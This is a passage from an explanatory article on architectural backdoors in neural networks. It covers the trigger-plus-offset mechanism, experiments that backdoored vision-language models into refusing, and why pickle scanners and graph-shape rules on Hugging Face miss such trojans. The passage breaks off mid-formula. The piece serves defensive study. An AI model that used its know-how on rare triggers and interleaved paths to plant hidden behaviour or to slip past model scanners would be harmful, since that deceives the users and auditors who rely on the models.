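# Why inspecting model files and computation graphs misses structural trojans

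## What is a structural trojan, and where in a model would it be?

A structural trojan is hidden behaviour that someone has built into the operations and connections of a neural network. It stays inactive until an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then changes the network's output in a way the attacker chose. Research papers mostly call it an architectural backdoor. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) defines a backdoor as hidden, unauthorised functionality that an attacker activates with a trigger, and an architectural backdoor as one that exists in the definition of the network's architecture.

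A model consists of an architecture and weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, often billions of them. The architecture determines how the model combines the weights with an input, including which numbers it multiplies together, in what order, and where each result goes next. Training a large model costs so much that most users download one someone else trained, trusting both its architecture and its weights.

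### A model as a graph of operations

A computation graph represents a model as a network of operations. Each node is one operation, and each edge carries data from one node to another. An operator is a type of operation, such as matrix multiplication, addition or comparison, and the same operator may appear at thousands of nodes in a large model.

The documentation of ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange, an open format for moving models between software frameworks) has an example with only two nodes. The first, MatMul, multiplies an input *x* by a matrix *a*. The second, Add, adds a vector *c* to the result. Put a third node after them and the graph can make a decision. Imagine a toy spam filter:

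x → MatMul → Add → ArgMax → label

The input x holds the number of links and the number of exclamation marks in a message, so one link and two exclamation marks give x = (1, 2). The matrix in this toy model sums the two counts into a spam score and leaves the score for "ordinary mail" at zero, which gives (3, 0). Add then adds c = (0, 1), and the scores become (3, 1). ArgMax returns the position of the larger number, so the label is "spam". Training could have produced other values for the matrix and for c, but it could not have changed the order of multiplication, addition and ArgMax, which is part of the architecture.

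Real graphs record somewhat more at each node. According to ONNX's *Introduction to the IR* (intermediate representation, a form between source code and machine instructions), a node stores the operator's type and domain, its settings, its inputs and its outputs. The domain identifies the set of operators that the operator belongs to, which for most nodes is the format's standard set. A custom operator comes from outside that set, and its behaviour depends on code that the graph does not contain. An edge can also carry a constant, so a graph may include fixed numbers that training did not set.

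### What the common formats hold

A downloaded file can contain a structural trojan only if it contains the model's structure or code that produces it. File formats differ in which of these they contain, if any.

| What the user downloads | What it holds | Where the graph comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle-based checkpoint | A program that rebuilds Python objects, usually the weights | Model code, normally separate |
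| safetensors file | Tensors (arrays of numbers) with their names, types and shapes | Model code, always separate |
| ONNX file | Graph and weights | The file itself |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Graph and weights, in one folder | The folder itself |
| Repository with Python model code | Source code for the architecture, plus weights in some other format | The code, when it runs |

Pickle is Python's built-in method for saving objects, and many PyTorch checkpoints use it. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loading program follows. These instructions can call functions, so a malicious file can run malicious code when it is loaded. A safetensors file can't do this because it contains only a short header describing the tensors, followed by their raw numbers. But the model's architecture is supplied separately, so a clean safetensors file is no evidence about it.

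An ONNX file contains both the graph and the weights. mmapped.blog's *ONNX introduction* shows the contents of a small one, which lists four blocks of weights and then the nodes that use them, each with the name of its operator. A SavedModel folder stores the graph in one file and the weights in others.

Repositories that ship Python code are the least restrictive case. The code defines the model, and the user's machine must run it to build the model's graph. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site. Hugging Face's software library loads a provider's own architecture code if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. Well-known models such as Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision-instruct also need this option, so a request to enable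 it does little to distinguish a malicious repository from a legitimate one.

A trojan can also enter a graph when the model is compiled or exported to a file. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey of the field, lists compromised compilers and export tools among the entry points. The exported graph then contains a trojan that is not in the source code.

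### Three threats that are easy to confuse

Suppose the spam filter comes from an attacker. Opening the file might run code that installs a password stealer. This is called load-time code, and it is the main threat that scanners on model hubs look for. It harms the computer, but the filter itself may still sort mail perfectly well.

Or the attacker might have trained the filter on doctored messages, so that a certain phrase lowers the spam score. This puts a backdoor in the values of the weights. Nothing unusual happens when the file opens, and the graph is identical to that of a clean filter.

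A structural trojan changes the graph itself, adding nodes that respond to the trigger and a connection through which they affect the result. Again, nothing unusual happens when the model is loaded, and the weights may be exactly those of a clean model. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the idea, showed that resetting the weights and retraining erases a backdoor in the weights but leaves a structural one working.

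In the conference version of that paper, Bober-Irizar and colleagues call their attacker's access "strictly weaker than arbitrary code execution". The attacker cannot read files or open network connections, and can only influence what the model computes. This can still be harmful because of what models decide. Langford and colleagues give the example of a licence-plate reader that reports a wrong number whenever a certain sticker is next to the plate, even though every other program on the machine works correctly.

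A single download can combine these threats, and a repository with Python code can contain all three. A structural trojan may also store some of its numbers among the weights, as Briglia and colleagues' does, while the structure that uses them is in the model definition. Someone who examined only the weight file would find one more array of numbers.

### An added term that is nearly always zero

Briglia and colleagues give the mechanism a compact form. Write h(x) for the numbers that a model has computed at some point inside it, given the input x. The altered model computes instead

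h'(x) = h(x) + T(x)s

T(x) is the trigger detector, which is 0 on ordinary inputs and 1 on inputs that contain the trigger. s is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the computation toward the result the attacker wants. The rest of the model runs as before, but on h'(x).

In the spam filter, h(x) was (3, 1). Let s be (0, 5). A message without the trigger gives T(x) = 0, so the scores remain (3, 1) and the label is "spam". The same message with the trigger gives (3, 6), and the filter lets it through.

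An accuracy test runs the model on a set of examples and counts the correct answers. If none of the examples contains the trigger, T(x) is 0 for every one of them, and h'(x) equals h(x). The later layers then receive the same numbers and return the same answers, right or wrong, so the score is the same as it would be without the trojan. A larger test set doesn't help unless it includes the trigger, and the attacker can pick a pattern that practically never occurs by chance. If the trigger appeared in one ordinary input out of a billion, a test with 10,000 examples would have about one chance in 100,000 of including it. Even then, the tester would see only one more mistake among the model's ordinary ones.

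The results on large models fit this account. Briglia and colleagues altered Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and LLaVA-1.5-7B, two vision-language models that answer questions about images. In one experiment, s pushed the model towards refusing to answer. With the trigger present, Qwen refused every question in both test sets, and LLaVA refused 98.7% in one and 99.8% in the other. Without the trigger, both models were as accurate as the unaltered versions. The trigger was a common English word that the researchers inserted into every question. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would need a rarer trigger to keep T(x) at 0 on ordinary inputs, since users would soon notice a model that refused whenever they typed an everyday word.

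The formula does not cover everything a structural trojan could do. Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch, and *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) is about trojans that exploit this. According to Childress and colleagues' summary of the paper, such a trojan can leak or alter the output for another user in the same batch.

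### How the idea arose

When Bober-Irizar and colleagues posted their preprint in June 2022, they found only two related pieces of work, both recent. One added a component to a network that verified a cryptographic signature and activated the backdoor. The other inserted a payload into a network that had already been compiled. Bober-Irizar and colleagues asked whether an architecture made of common components could hide a backdoor by itself, whatever its weights.

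The researchers tested the trojan on AlexNet, an older image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They modified one layer in the middle of the network and added a connection to it directly from the input image. This connection was necessary because once an image has passed through several layers whose weights the attacker does not know, no fixed component can detect whether it contained the trigger.

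When each picture had a small checkerboard in the corner, the modified network's accuracy dropped to 10.0%, the same as guessing among ten classes. The unmodified network scored 77.8% on the same pictures, so the checkerboard alone did little harm. On clean pictures, the modified network scored 80.2% and the unmodified one 81.4%. These figures come from the best of 50 training runs for each attack, so the 1.2-point gap is only a rough measure of the accuracy lost. The detector produced weak signals on clean pictures, so this first T(x) was not a true switch between 0 and 1. It also recognised only the checkerboard, and it could cause a wrong answer but could not control which wrong answer came out. The work appeared at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, in 2023.

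Langford and colleagues, including four of the same five researchers, removed these limits in a February 2024 preprint and published the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. They showed that an attacker can build an exact detector for any chosen pattern from standard operations with no trainable numbers, and can also choose the resulting output. In the same AlexNet test, their version scored 81.4% on clean pictures, the same as the unmodified network, and 10.0% on triggered ones. More tellingly, when they trained models with and without a trojan from the same random starting point, the final weights were identical to the last bit. This follows from the formula, because if T(x) is 0 on every training example, the errors and the corrections made in training are the same at every step.

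Their paper also narrows down where in a model a structural trojan could be. The trojan has to detect the trigger, carry a signal, and feed that signal back into the main computation. Detection must happen where the attacker knows what the numbers mean without knowing the weights. In most networks, this means the raw input, the final output, or any part whose weights are frozen. The signal can travel along a separate path, through the network's ordinary layers, or by a route that leaves the main computation and rejoins it several times. It can re-enter at almost any later point. Briglia and colleagues, for instance, read the trigger from the incoming text and added s many layers later.

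Langford and colleagues assume a fairly careful victim, who checks the model definition for obvious tricks, runs a checkpoint scanner, keeps the model in a sandbox, trains it on their own data, and finally exports it to a plain graph format such as ONNX, which discards the Python code. The first trojan relied on operations that ONNX did not support. The later designs use supported operations, so they remain in the exported graph.

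## What do the scanners on model hubs check?

Langford and colleagues describe a careful victim who runs a checkpoint scanner before using a model. Hugging Face has usually scanned the files already, since it does so on upload and shows the results on the model's page. The scanners mostly look for code that runs when a model is loaded, but they differ in which files they can read and how they decide that code is dangerous.

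### Which scanners Hugging Face runs now

In July 2026, the menu beside the *Malware Scanning* page in Hugging Face's documentation listed five checks. ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, scans every file in a repository each time the owner changes something. PickleScan reads pickle files. According to the security company JFrog, Hugging Face built it with Microsoft. Secrets scanning searches for passwords and access keys that uploaders have left in by mistake. The other two are Protect AI's Guardian and JFrog's own scanner, both commercial.

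VirusTotal, a service that gathers the results of many antivirus programs, is a sixth scanner, although the July 2026 menu had no entry for it. It joined in October 2025, when *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero) announced continuous scanning of more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories. Its results partly duplicate those of the other scanners, because VirusTotal (2025) was then adding PickleScan and another model scanner, ModelScan, to its own tools.

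ClamAV's contribution is harder to judge. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, an older page still online, warns that ClamAV does not cover attacks through pickle files. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has since extended it to cover threats specific to AI models, and Hugging Face's chief technology officer called the new protection comprehensive.

### From upload to label

Suppose an attacker uploads the toy spam filter as a PyTorch checkpoint that also installs a password stealer. A scanner has to identify the file type before it can look for the stealer. JFrog's scanner uses the file's extension and its header, the identifying bytes at the start. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists nine types that the scanner covers, including PyTorch checkpoints, plain pickles, SavedModel and H5 (an older format of the Keras framework), but not ONNX or safetensors.

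An antivirus program compares the file's bytes with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. If the stealer is old and its program is inside the checkpoint, a signature may match. Signatures work less well on the pickle format itself, where a short instruction to call an ordinary Python function can cause harm.

A pickle scanner therefore reads the instructions. Some import a function by name, and others call an imported function. Hugging Face uses a module from Python's standard library to list the instructions without executing them. A pickle that stores one sentence of text has five instructions and imports nothing, but a model has to import a few functions that the loading program needs to rebuild the tensors. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, found three to five imported names in models from 12 of the 16 machine-learning libraries they studied, and 63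 in models from YOLOv11, an image-recognition library.

The scanner then compares the imported names with either a denylist, which stops only the names on it, or an allowlist, which stops every name not on it. With a denylist, the functions that rebuild the spam filter's tensors pass, and the function that starts the password stealer is stopped only if someone has listed it.

Hugging Face shows users the imported names next to each pickle file and highlights those that look suspicious, but users must decide what a highlighted name means. Kellas and colleagues give the example of ner-english-fast, a model with over a million downloads that finds names of people and places in English text. The site warned that some of the model's imports needed attention. The researchers concluded that the model was harmless after reading its instructions and then the source code of the library that made it,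 which is more work than most users would do for a download.

### How PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling differ

PickleScan reads pickle files, including those inside PyTorch's zip archives. Its repository contains lists of safe and unsafe imports, which the maintainers extend when someone reports a mistake. In a demonstration from the repository's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, the tool scans a model called "totally-harmless-model" and reports that the model imports `eval`, a function that runs text as Python code.

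ModelScan, an open-source tool from Protect AI, reads more formats. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* lists H5, pickle and SavedModel. ModelScan also uses denylists, and because a SavedModel contains a computation graph, it has a list of forbidden operators too. These are operators that can reach outside the model, so the list isn't a check on the architecture. In tests reported in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026), ModelScan flagged graphs containing TensorFlow's operators for remote calls, which are requests for another program to do something. It also flagged clean models that contained the same operators.

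Denylists are always incomplete, because nobody can list every function in every Python library that could do harm.

Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist for this reason. Its developers collected 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories, examined their imports, and allowed the ones that seemed harmless. An allowed import must not be able to run code, change an object's attributes, give access to other Python objects, or start loading a second pickle. Users can run Fickling on a file before loading it, or turn it on inside their own program, where it checks each import as the file loads and stops at the first one that is not on the list. Hugging Face does not name Fickling among its scanners.

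Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that Fickling caught 100% of malicious files in the company's benchmark and passed 99% of clean ones. The benchmark was fairly easy because the developers made the malicious files by inserting payloads into clean files, and the clean files came from the same site as the files used to build the allowlist.

### A comparison on 336 files

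Ali and Case built ModelShield, which checks what a model does when it runs rather than the names of functions. It loads the model in an isolated process, gives it a made-up input such as a random image, and records the system calls, which are requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file, starting another program or connecting to a network. It then identifies which calls came from the model and compares their sequence with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, such as reading a private key and sending a similar number of bytes over the network.

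The researchers compared ModelShield with other tools on a collection of 252 clean and 84 malicious models that Kellas and colleagues had assembled for their own tool, PickleBall. Two earlier scanners had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two. The collection is therefore a good test of whether a tool detects the kinds of malicious models that people already know how to find.

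| Tool | Basis for its decision | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Clean files flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Lists of imports | 5 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Denylists | 9 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Denylist and other fixed rules | 2 | 91 |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 82 | 252 |
| PickleBall | Separate allowlist for each library | 0 | 51 |
| DynaHug | System calls during loading | 0 | 252 |
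| ModelShield | System calls during loading and use | 37 | 0 |

PickleScan and ModelScan raised their 16 false alarms over `getattr`, a common Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Kellas and colleagues had already run ModelScan on the same files and got the same totals. They traced five of its nine misses to functions missing from its denylist. ModelAudit missed fewer files but raised false alarms on over a third of the clean ones, partly because it flagged the names of some model parameters as dangerous functions. DynaHug missed none, but only because it flagged every file in the collection. Its developers had trained it on models that generate text, and it classified the others as abnormal.

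PickleBall analyzes a library's source code to determine which functions a model made with that library should need, and blocks all others during loading. In Kellas and colleagues' own test, it blocked all 84 malicious files, but also 51 harmless models that used functions missing from its lists. PyTorch's built-in weights-only unpickler, which has a much shorter allowlist, also blocked all 84 malicious files, along with 95 harmless models. It has been PyTorch's default since version 2.6, although some libraries turn it off so that their models will load.

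Fickling's result differs greatly from the one its developers published. Ali and Case explain that it could not parse PyTorch's archive formats and crashed on some pickle instructions. It is odd for a tool that cannot open files to flag all the clean ones and miss nearly all the malicious ones, but this would happen if the test counted every failure to read a file as a wrong answer. Fickling did far better on a second set of 41 malicious models, where it caught all 19 plain pickle files but only 4 of the 9 in PyTorch formats. The allowlist seems to work when Fickling can read the file, so anyone using it on PyTorch checkpoints should first check that it can read them.

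ModelShield missed the most malicious files of any tool except Fickling. Its 37 misses break down as follows:

- 23 files ran without doing anything that ModelShield counts as harmful. Sixteen of them only printed text, and four wrote files to unimportant places. The other three compiled some code without running it, opened a debugger, or rebuilt an array of numbers.
- 9 files did not suit the test machine. Five needed Python packages that were missing, and four were for Windows, while the machine ran Linux.
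- 4 files were broken, either because of errors in their code or because they referred to a file that was not there.
- 1 file contained no malicious code and was in the malicious set by mistake.

When the researchers installed the missing packages, ModelShield caught those five files, leaving 32 misses. They stress that it recognised every harmful sequence it recorded. This is a fair defence of the classifier, but many users would still want a warning about a file that prints a message when it loads, because its author has shown that it can run code. The static scanners, which read files without running them, are better at catching such files. Ali and Case recommend using both kinds of scanner.

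A quarter of the files in this collection are malicious, but the proportion on a real hub is tiny. Ali and Case ran the static scanners on 10,000 models from Hugging Face. Together the scanners flagged 565, and the researchers confirmed by manual inspection that 8 of these were malicious. So a user who sees a warning is probably looking at a harmless model, which makes warnings easy to ignore. ModelShield caught 5 of the 8 malicious models.

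The same researchers used ModelShield to scan 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between late March and early May 2026. They found the 41 malicious models on which Fickling did better. ModelAudit caught 38 of them, Fickling 33, PickleScan 23 and ModelScan 12. ModelShield's 41 out of 41 doesn't measure its accuracy, because the set contains only models it found. One of the models gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer, and users had downloaded it 108 times in three days without any warning from the site's scanners.

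### When "Safe" means "not examined"

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) found that Hugging Face labels each file with the most severe result from its scanners. If one scanner reports "Unsafe" and the others report no issue, the file is labelled "Unsafe". If no scanner reports a problem, the file is labelled "Safe", even if some scanners could not read it.

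With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded eleven test files, some harmless and some that would open a command shell on the user's computer. Two of the malicious files were in the .skops format, which Hugging Face had introduced as a safer alternative to pickle for models made with the scikit-learn library. None of the site's scanners supported the format. For both files, PickleScan returned "not a pickle", JFrog returned "not a model", and ClamAV and Protect AI returned "No issue". The site labeled both files "Safe".

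The results "Not a pickle" and "not a model" at least suggest that the scanner did not support the file's format. Users could not infer this from "No issue", because Protect AI gave the same result for harmless Keras files, a format it does support. ClamAV returned "No issue" for all eleven files. The experiment predates VirusTotal's joining, and the developers of .skops have since fixed the flaws that the two files exploited, so the same upload might get a different label today. A new format could still cause the same problem if the site passes any file in which a scanner finds nothing.

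Another malicious file never got a label because it got stuck in JFrog's queue both times it was uploaded. A missing badge on Hugging Face can mean that the scan is waiting to start, is still running, or has failed. Running ModelScan locally can avoid some of this uncertainty, since it has an option to list the files it skipped.

Labels can also be too severe. Digregorio and colleagues included two harmless Keras files with a Lambda layer, a component that lets a model carry its own Python function. Both got the label "Unsafe". According to JFrog's documentation, some harmless models have Hugging Face's "Dangerous" label and some malicious ones lack it.

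Users seem to find the scanners reassuring anyway. The same researchers surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners, such as Hugging Face. The sample is small, and the researchers treat it as indicative only.

### Why a structural trojan passes

All of these results concern code that a model file runs on the user's computer. In most cases the code runs when the file loads, although in 19 of the 41 models that ModelShield found, it ran only when someone used the model. Digregorio and colleagues define their attacker as one who targets the host system rather than the way the model functions. Kellas and colleagues exclude backdoors in the weights, and they count a file as malicious when its pickle instructions call functions that the model does not need. None of the three studies tested a structural trojan,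 so even if a scanner caught all 84 malicious files with no false alarms, that result would not show whether it could detect a trojan in a graph that makes no forbidden call.

Instead of a password stealer, the attacker could add T(x)s to the spam filter's scores. If the upload is an ONNX file, PickleScan has no pickle to read, and the format is not on JFrog's list. Even a scanner that checked ONNX operators against a denylist would find only the arithmetic and comparisons that other models use. If the upload is a checkpoint with only the weights, it imports the same few functions as a clean checkpoint, and the trojan is in the model code.

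ModelShield does run the model, but on a made-up input for which T(x) would almost certainly be 0. Even an input that happened to contain the trigger would hardly help, because the filter would only compute different scores, which it can do without opening a file or a network connection. A "safe" result would be correct in the scanners' sense, because loading the file does not harm the computer. Some scanners have separate rules for suspicious graph structures, but these tests did not measure them.

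Moving from pickle to safetensors removes load-time code but does not stop a structural trojan. Many popular repositories also still contain pickle files. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, often next to a safetensors copy of the same model. Even in a repository without pickle, the risk depends largely on who wrote the separate model code. The uploader did not write it if it comes from a well-known library that the user has already installed. But if the code comes from the same repository as the weights, the uploader controls both, and the label on the safetensors file covers only the weights.

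The survey suggests that people overlook the risk in the model definition. Digregorio and colleagues showed participants two versions of a PyTorch loading script, one that loads whatever the file contains and one that loads only weights. The researchers explained that the second version needs a separate model definition, possibly from code that someone else has shared. Even so, the number of participants worried about malicious code fell from 28 with the first version to 13 with the second.

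## Can a scanner recognise a trojan by the shape of the graph?

Protect AI and JFrog have published rules that concern the graph itself. Protect AI, whose Guardian scanner runs on Hugging Face, has PAIT-ONNX-200 for ONNX files and PAIT-TF-200 for TensorFlow SavedModels. JFrog has ONNX-BACKDOOR. All three rules apply to formats that contain a graph, so they can't cover safetensors files or Python code that builds the graph on the user's machine.

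The toy spam filter shows what such a rule could look for. In the clean filter, only one route leads from the message to the label, through MatMul, Add and ArgMax. The trojan's extra term, T(x)s, adds a second route from the message to the scores just before ArgMax. A program can find this route by following the edges from input to output and reporting any path that avoids the trained weights. This works without knowing the trigger or running the model.

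### What the vendors disclose

Palo Alto Networks, the security company that bought Protect AI, now has Protect AI's rules in its database. Its *Understanding Model Threats* describes an architectural backdoor as "typically a parallel path from model input to model output". According to the company, a flag means the file is in ONNX format and contains such a backdoor.

The company does not disclose which nodes and connections count as a parallel path, how the rule treats harmless paths of the same kind, or how often it is wrong. Protect AI's *Understanding Model Threats*, an earlier copy of the page, had essentially the same text. For the TensorFlow rule, Palo Alto Networks repeats the definition without adding detail about the pattern. It advises users to download only from trusted sources, check signatures, and look at the graph in a viewer. For ONNX, it assumes the model has a problem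 and suggests contacting the creator, who should then explain in the release notes how they corrected it.

The definition holds only "typically", so some trojans may not fit it. Langford and colleagues describe three routes for the trojan's signal, and only the separate path is clearly parallel to the main computation. A signal that travels through the network's ordinary layers needs no parallel path, and one that repeatedly leaves and rejoins the main computation may appear only as short detours. Childress and colleagues conclude that static graph inspection finds obvious branches but often misses logic interleaved with the rest of the model.

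A list of known bad patterns would be incomplete even for separate paths. Langford and colleagues used a computer search to count the ways of building one basic logic component from four standard operations, and found 1,067 exact versions and 7,709 slightly inaccurate ones. The number rises steeply as more operations are allowed, so they consider listing every version infeasible.

JFrog's *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* says an attacker might add hidden layers that activate under specific conditions, structures that bypass important computations, or conditional execution paths. JFrog classifies the threat as one that acts when someone queries the model, not when they load it. JFrog does not explain how its scanner recognises these structures or give an error rate.

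It isn't clear which files JFrog's rule covers. When JFrog (2025) announced its scanner on Hugging Face, it included ONNX backdoors among the attacks the scanner tries to detect, but its documentation doesn't list ONNX as a supported file type. JFrog also promised evidence for each finding, such as the decompiled code of a malicious payload. A structural trojan may have no such code, so the equivalent evidence would be the suspicious nodes and an explanation of what they do together.

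Vendors have a reason to keep the exact pattern secret, since an attacker who knew it could design around it. An error rate would be much less useful to an attacker, and users could use it to judge how seriously to take a flag.

The individual records don't help much either. Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* records a 27 July 2026 scan of a model in NVIDIA's repository. It gives the rule's code, the description "ONNX Model Contains Architectural Backdoor" and the result "Suspicious", but no node or path. The description states that the model contains a backdoor, while the result only marks it as suspicious. Protect AI's *uwg / upscaler*, a record from October 2024, has the overall label "Safe", although the same rule's result is "Suspicious". A user who wants to check either finding has to search the whole graph for the part that matched.

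### What the 352,000 issues were

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by 1 April 2025 Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories. The scanner had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, or about seven per affected model.

These issues were of all kinds, as Guardian also checks for pickle files that run code when they load, archives that can write files outside their own folder, and Keras models that exploit a flaw in the framework. It treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the author intended, so even the load-time findings are not a count of attacks. Protect AI had recently extended its structural rules from ONNX to TensorFlow and said this had "identified additional architectural backdoors", but it didn't say how many.

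Childress and colleagues misdescribe this figure in the introduction to their survey, where they write that Guardian flagged all 352,000 issues for subgraphs (parts of a graph) resembling architectural backdoors. Only the two structural rules look for suspicious subgraphs. Later in the survey, they correctly describe the figure as a total of unsafe or suspicious findings.

JFrog, which was promoting a competing scanner, also claimed in its announcement that more than 96% of the models marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning were false alarms. It said Hugging Face had marked over 28,000 models as "suspicious", so many that users ignored the label. Neither figure is specific to structural flags. Nobody seems to have published how many structural flags there are, or what share of them are correct.

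### The SoccerTwos files

Childress and colleagues name one flagged file, SoccerTwos.onnx, which contains a network that controls players in a simple football game. Developers train these networks with ML-Agents, a toolkit from the game-engine company Unity, by having copies play against each other. One user's training settings, posted on Hugging Face, specify two layers of 256 units each, which is tiny by current standards.

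Many different files have this name, because training a SoccerTwos player is an exercise in Hugging Face's reinforcement learning course. The survey does not specify which one. One candidate is in *MLAgents-SoccerTwos*, a repository on Unity's own Hugging Face account. A Hugging Face employee uploaded that file, and the site labelled it "Suspicious". The site gave the same label to a file in his personal repository, *ML-Agents-SoccerTwos-Bad*, where "Bad" presumably means that the player is poor at football.

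Hugging Face also labelled other people's players suspicious. It marked five files in *ML-Agents-SoccerTwos*, a repository from an unrelated account, and two ONNX files in another user's *ML-Agents-SoccerTwos-bad*. Those two files were saved at different points in training and have different weights, so the label probably depends on structure they share. None of these pages shows the rule behind the label, but the survey quotes Guardian's label for SoccerTwos.onnx as "Suspicious-ONNX model contains architectural backdoor."

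The same rule also flagged players for other games. Palo Alto Networks' *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget* and *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids* show results for PAIT-ONNX-200 from October 2024. Both games are exercises in the same course, and students train the players with the same toolkit.

The toolkit's normal export code may have caused so many flags on students' homework by producing a structure that resembles the pattern, or someone may have compromised the toolkit so that it adds a trojan to every exported model. The first explanation is much more likely. For example, some game-playing models receive a list of currently illegal moves as a second input. The graph applies that list close to the output, which creates a short path that bypasses most of the network. Guardian may have matched this path in these files, but that is a guess.

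The network is so small that an expert could probably settle the question in an afternoon, but no public analysis of a flagged SoccerTwos.onnx appears to exist. In their survey, Childress and colleagues contradict themselves about what the flags prove. In the passage on compilers, they call Protect AI's findings the "first confirmed examples" in the wild of trojans added during compilation or export. Elsewhere they write that they don't count the suspicious branches as confirmed exploits, because no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger them.

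The cautious passage fits the evidence better. To confirm a trojan, someone would have to find an input that activates the branch and show that the branch then changes the output in a way that would serve an attacker. To confirm that the trojan was added during export, they would also need the model from before export. The public records contain neither such a demonstration nor the earlier model. The survey also proposes adding the models Guardian flagged to benchmarks for backdoor detectors. Unless someone analyses those models first, a detector could score well by repeating Guardian's mistakes.

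In at least one case, a model's developers have disputed the flag. In *security warning on model.onnx*, the user hugging-joe asked Minish Lab about an architectural-backdoor warning on its text model potion-base-8M. The developers replied that they thought it was a false positive. They linked to their public export code, which they said contained no suspicious branches, and suggested that the model's unconventional design had triggered the warning. Their explanation is plausible because the model mostly looks up stored numbers for each piece of text and averages them, with few of the layers a scanner might be designed for. Still, the developers were judging their own model, and clean export code is only relevant if it produced the file on the site.

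### Ordinary models with the same shapes

Suppose an honest developer notices that the toy spam filter is too strict with messages without links. They add a node that checks whether the number of links is zero. If it is, the graph adds (0, 5) to the scores. A message with no links and three exclamation marks used to score (3, 1) and go to spam. Now it scores (3, 6) and gets through.

This correction has the form T(x)s. The route starts at the input, avoids the trained weights, stays at zero until a condition holds, and then overrides the result. An attacker could add the same nodes to help a spammer who never uses links. A scanner could not distinguish the two cases, because they differ only in whether the filter's users want that behaviour.

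Larger models contain many structures that resemble parts of a trojan:

| Structure | What it normally does | How it resembles a trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Skip connection | Adds a layer's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train | A second route rejoins the main computation |
| Gate | Multiplies a signal by a number, often between 0 and 1, that depends on the input | T(x) also switches a signal on or off |
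| Expert routing | Sends each input to a few of many subnetworks | Most subnetworks are inactive on a given input |
| Mask | Hides certain positions, such as empty space after a short sentence | Fixed numbers or comparisons cancel part of the computation |
| Hard-coded constant | Rescales an image or sets a threshold | Like s, it is a number that training did not set |
| Conditional branch | Runs different nodes in different situations, such as at the start of a generated answer | Some nodes run only when a condition holds |
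| Detection post-processing | Converts an object detector's raw output into boxes and discards weak or overlapping ones | Many operations without trained weights sit near the output |

A rule that flagged every path bypassing a layer would be unusable because skip connections do the same thing. It would flag ResNet, one of the best-known families of image models, and practically every large language model. Childress and colleagues call skip connections "perfectly benign" and widely used, and consider them a security concern only when an attacker uses the extra route to hide something. A rule that flagged only paths bypassing all the trained layers would avoid most of these false alarms, but it would miss trojans that rejoin the network halfway, as Bober-Irizar and colleagues' original trojan did.

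To defend against trojans, Langford and colleagues recommend checking the compiled graph for separate or interleaved paths, but they warn that many harmless graphs also look suspicious. Their example is YOLOv5, a popular object detector, which they describe as completely benign even though the lower part of its graph "looks a lot like a backdoor".

The resemblance probably comes from how YOLOv5 produces its output. It detects objects at three scales, so several branches leave the network at different depths and come together near the end. In a typical exported graph, each branch rearranges its numbers and combines them with fixed grids and box sizes to locate the objects. Someone who knows how the detector works would expect this, but a program that analyses only the connections could find what looks like several detours with constants that rejoin just before the output.

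The researchers also suggest a stricter rule, which is to forbid stacks of operations that have no trained weights, since an exact trigger detector needs them. But they point out that harmless models also contain such stacks. One is Mish, a function that some networks apply after each layer:

Mish(x) = x · tanh(ln(1 + eˣ))

If an export tool writes Mish as separate nodes, x splits into two routes. One goes through the exponential, addition, logarithm and tanh, and the other goes straight to the multiplication that joins them. This is a small gate, and a network may contain dozens of them. Langford and colleagues would exempt Mish by name. The scanner's developers would then have to recognise each new harmless design before it caused many false alarms.

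They expect the problem to get worse as more developers use automated architecture search, in which a program tries many designs and keeps those that are fast and accurate. The resulting designs often contain odd combinations of components and unexplained numbers. The code for MobileNetV3, a widely used image model for phones, has a long table of such numbers. Nobody may be able to explain why a particular number is there, except that it worked.

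### How often would a flag be right?

The vendors don't publish error rates, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose a hub has 2.1 million models, of which 1 in 100,000, or 21 models, contain a structural trojan. Suppose also that a scanner detects 90% of the trojaned models and raises a false alarm on 1% of the clean ones. Both rates would be impressive for a rule based on the shape of the graph.

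| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| Clean | 21,000 | 2,078,979 | 2,099,979 |

The scanner flags about 21,000 models, and 19 of them have a trojan. Bayes' rule gives the same result for a single model. Write p for the proportion of models with a trojan, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. The chance that a flagged model has a trojan is

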